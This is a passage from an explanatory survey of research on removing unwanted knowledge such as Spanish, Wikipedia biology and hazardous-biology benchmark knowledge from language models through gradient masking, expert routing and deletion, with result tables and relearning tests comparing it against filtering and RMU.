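They also measured how much Spanish had leaked into the other weights. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.007. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, though all of these models are very small. Some Spanish also remained by design, because both languages trained the word embeddings, which the researchers did not delete.

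To look for absorption directly, Shilov and colleagues switched off the masking in a trained model and compared gradient sizes, dividing each by the size of the weights. Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the reserved weights than English text did, as expected if absorption had occurred. In the other weights, the two languages produced gradients of similar size, although those weights had apparently learned little Spanish. Judged by gradient size alone, they would have looked nearly as important to Spanish as to English. The researchers suggest that a gradient's direction matters as well as its size.

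### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

Real labels are less tidy than those for two languages, since an article about medicine may contain a good deal of biology. Shilov and colleagues therefore trained a model with 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia, where articles classified as biology made up 3.7% of the text. They compared masking with a weak filter, which removed only those articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much ordinary training would give the same loss:

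| Subject | Masking, then deletion | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1% | 5% | 4% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 62% | 93% | 33% |
| General knowledge | 95% | 110% | 115% |

Masking left the model with the least knowledge of biology while keeping more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. Measured on general knowledge, it wasted about 5% of the training compute (6% by another of the paper's figures). The filtered models score above 100% because filtering out biology articles left more time to train on others. The earlier stop-gradient method did much worse, ending with about the same losses as the weak filter had a fifth of the way through training. Targeting military articles instead of biology gave similar results.

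Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, reused the Wikipedia setup but never deleted the reserved weights. They trained six models, masking gradients in anywhere from none to all of the training steps, then applied three standard unlearning methods. With two of the methods, the most heavily masked models lost about a quarter as much general performance as the unmasked model for the same amount of forgetting. With the third, the difference was small. The activations for articles on neighbouring subjects also drifted away from those for other non-biology articles, although training treated both groups alike. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that the reserved weights were absorbing the biology in the articles on neighbouring subjects.

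### Relearning tests

After deletion, the model may still store its knowledge of biology but be unable to use it. A *relearning test* checks for this by fine-tuning the model on the removed subject and measuring how quickly its performance recovers. Any capable model can learn biology, so the useful comparison is with a model that never learned it.

Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until it matched an ordinary model's loss on biology. For comparison they included RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which takes a finished model and pushes its activations on unwanted text in a random direction:

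| Method | Biology text needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens |
| Masking, then deletion | 92 million tokens |

RMU had evidently hidden most of the biology without erasing it. The masked model needed as much text as one trained without any of the biology articles, which is good evidence that its remaining weights stored little biology.

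A model that is worse in general might also relearn more slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues used versions of the filtered models from earlier in training, when their general loss was close to the masked model's. In this comparison, the masked model recovered at about the same rate as the weakly filtered one. Its loss on biology fell faster at first, which they take as a sign that the deletion had removed part of the knowledge only superficially.

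### Knowledge that is already in the weights

Masking during training doesn't help remove an unwanted subject that a model has already learned, because it only controls which weights later training changes. Suppose P in the two-layer network already gives Shanghai for Zhu, and we then add an empty Q. Another sentence about Zhu produces no error, so Q learns nothing, and deleting Q leaves the answer in P.

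In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026), Jin, Ma and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to move hazardous knowledge out of finished mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for every token. The researchers added eight new experts to each layer, intending to fill them with hazardous knowledge and then remove them. Each new expert began as a copy of an original expert that the router chose more often for hazardous text than for general text. They also scaled down the original experts they had copied, to weaken what those experts stored.

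They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology on which guessing scores 25%. One of their models, Intern-S2, originally scored 83.4%. With gradient masking alone, hazardous text updated only the new experts, and general text updated only the old ones. With the new experts removed, the model still scored 68.4%.

The full method has two more parts. The new experts are switched off while the model trains on general text, so the original experts have to manage without them. Two extra losses also teach the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and general text elsewhere. The table shows what each part contributed:

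| Training method | Score with the new experts | Score without them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient masking only | 84.2% | 68.4% | 15.8 points |
| With new experts off for general text | 84.0% | 70.2% | 13.8 points |
| With the router losses | 80.7% | 65.9% | 14.8 points |
| With both | 79.4% | 64.3% | 15.1 points |

The full method left a lower score than masking alone after the new experts were removed, but the removal itself lowered the score no more than it did with masking alone. The score had already fallen by nearly 5 points with all the experts in place. The additions to masking therefore seem to have erased some knowledge from the original experts without moving more of it into the new ones. The smaller differences in the table may be noise, since each row comes from a single run.

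A score of 64.3% is still far above guessing, so Jin and colleagues finished with a light application of RMU. The next table gives the WMDP-Bio scores of all three models they studied. The fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, from which they had removed the life sciences:

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
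| New experts removed | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts removed, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| The same, then fine-tuned | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuned with the new experts in place, then removed | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| RMU alone | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

The complete method reduced Intern-S2's general knowledge only moderately. Before fine-tuning, it lowered the model's score on the MMLU benchmark from 85.0% to 81.0%, and most of the loss was in biology and health.

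In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning the finished model returned the score almost exactly to its level before RMU. The fine-tuning data contained no life sciences, so the remaining weights must have held the recovered knowledge all along. Fine-tuning did not restore what was lost when the experts were removed. Keeping the new experts in place during fine-tuning and removing them afterwards gave the best results. A developer can do this before releasing a model, but someone with only the public version can't, because they don't have the experts.

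Jin and colleagues argue that the new experts store the hazardous knowledge, because putting them back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model scored 62.9% without these experts before RMU, so other weights could already support much of the higher score. RMU had changed only the experts in a few early layers, and the new experts may let hazardous text bypass the changed ones, in which case they are partly a readout of knowledge stored elsewhere.

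A control experiment has a similar limitation. Intern-S2 scored 64.3% with the new experts removed and 78.9% with an equal number of random original experts removed instead. But across the three models, the new experts received 65–76% of the router's weight on hazardous biology text, so most random experts contributed much less to processing that text. A stricter control would remove experts that the router uses as often as the new ones.

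### How far a mask supports a storage claim

Blocking gradients during training ensures that the labelled examples don't change the protected weights, which gradients measured afterwards can't establish. Boglioni and colleagues used this to test MemFlex, an unlearning method that compares gradients to choose which modules to change. Its changes were barely more concentrated in the weights that had learned the personal details than in other weights. Those weights were scattered at random, which puts a method that chooses whole modules at a disadvantage, but MemFlex was no more precise within the modules it chose.

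However, the mask doesn't show that the permitted weights learned anything. When Boglioni and colleagues allowed each group of details to change only 1% or 2% of the eligible weights, the models memorized too few of the details to be useful, so they settled on 5%. The Wikipedia model also learned too little. Even before the deletion, it was only as good at biology as an ordinary model 15% of the way through training. Much of its low score after the deletion therefore reflects biology it never learned, rather than biology stored in the deleted weights.

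Shilov and colleagues also tried a looser version that had more reserved neurons and also let biology text update the embeddings and the MLPs' second matrices. Its performance on biology was equivalent to 70% of ordinary training before the deletion and 12% afterwards. This version removed biology less completely, but the large fall is better evidence that the reserved weights had been necessary for biology.

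Weights that a concept depends on may only read it out, so showing that they store it also requires a relearning test. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned their 800-million-weight model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. The model resisted relearning about as well as models trained on filtered data, while a standard unlearning method lost most of its effect. Half of the labelled batches had also updated the shared weights, so the evidence that those weights stored little about the removed subjects comes from the relearning test, not the mask.
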